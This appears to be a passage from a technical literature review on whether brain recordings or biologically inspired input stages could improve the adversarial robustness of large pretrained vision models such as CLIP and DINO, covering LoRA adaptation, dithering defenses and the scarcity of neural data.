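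There also appears to be no published experiment that fine-tunes a CLIP-type or DINO-type model on fMRI, EEG or neuron recordings and then measures its robustness. Many studies instead use these models to decode or analyze brain data. *Optimal Transport for Brain-Image Alignment* (2025) keeps CLIP frozen and trains a second network to convert fMRI signals into CLIP's features. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) does something similar with EEG. *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations* (2025) uses regression to compare 60 pretrained models with fMRI responses. All three leave the vision model's weights unchanged, so they can't affect its robustness.

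*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of CLIP. On two fMRI datasets, decoders that predicted the robust version's features were better at identifying which picture a person had seen. This suggests that robust training makes CLIP's features easier to predict from brain activity, but it doesn't show that brain data would make CLIP robust.

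The closest test of neural data is an EEG experiment by Guo, Choksi and colleagues, in which using EEG data gave small gains over the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without it. The result could differ for a backbone trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### Why these experiments are difficult

Pretrained weights are fitted to a particular input. In a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the first layer receives 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers per patch. For a 224 × 224 image, the VOneBlock outputs 512 channels at 56 × 56 positions, which gives 4 × 4 × 512 = 8,192 numbers for the same patch. The original first layer can't take an input of this size, and the later layers weren't trained on features computed from it. VOneNets avoid this problem because their transition layer and all later layers are trained on the VOneBlock's output.

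FOVI makes a milder change because it can reuse the pretrained first-layer filters, but even then the frozen DINOv3 did badly. Blauch and colleagues adapted it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices of rank r, and α scales the correction. For a 384 × 384 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 147,456. On 100 ImageNet categories, adapting the first layer and the first half of the transformer with LoRA beat the frozen model by about 30% and full fine-tuning by about 10%. Full fine-tuning overfitted more, which suggests that adding a front end could easily make a large model lose some of what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning alone can also change robustness, so the control network needs the same fine-tuning without the front end.

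An input stage would be most useful where a user can't retrain the backbone. *Dithering Defense* (2026) makes this case for a non-biological stage that reduces the number of brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors to neighbouring pixels. It places this stage before DINOv2 and before PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen SigLIP encoder, and argues that adversarially training the encoder would mean retraining the whole system. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that retraining the whole system isn't always necessary. When they replaced only LLaVA's visual backbone with their fine-tuned CLIP, question-answering accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 2.5% to 30.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 55.3% to 47.5%.

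The main obstacle to neural-data regularization is the shortage of data. The Natural Scenes Dataset covers eight people. Shao and colleagues' main results come from one participant who saw 9,841 pictures, while CLIP was trained on about 40,000 times as many. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024), which uses a pretrained transformer to study what different brain regions respond to, warns that biases in the fMRI data can affect what its model learns and calls for larger and more varied recordings.

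A small dataset can make a large model more robust. DAFT fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, or 0.03% of the number in CLIP's original training set. This raised accuracy under attacks of size 2/255 from zero to 38.9%, because every training step included examples of how the model's features should behave under attack. Recordings of neural responses to clean photographs contain no such examples, so collecting more recordings of this kind might not be enough to make a large model robust.
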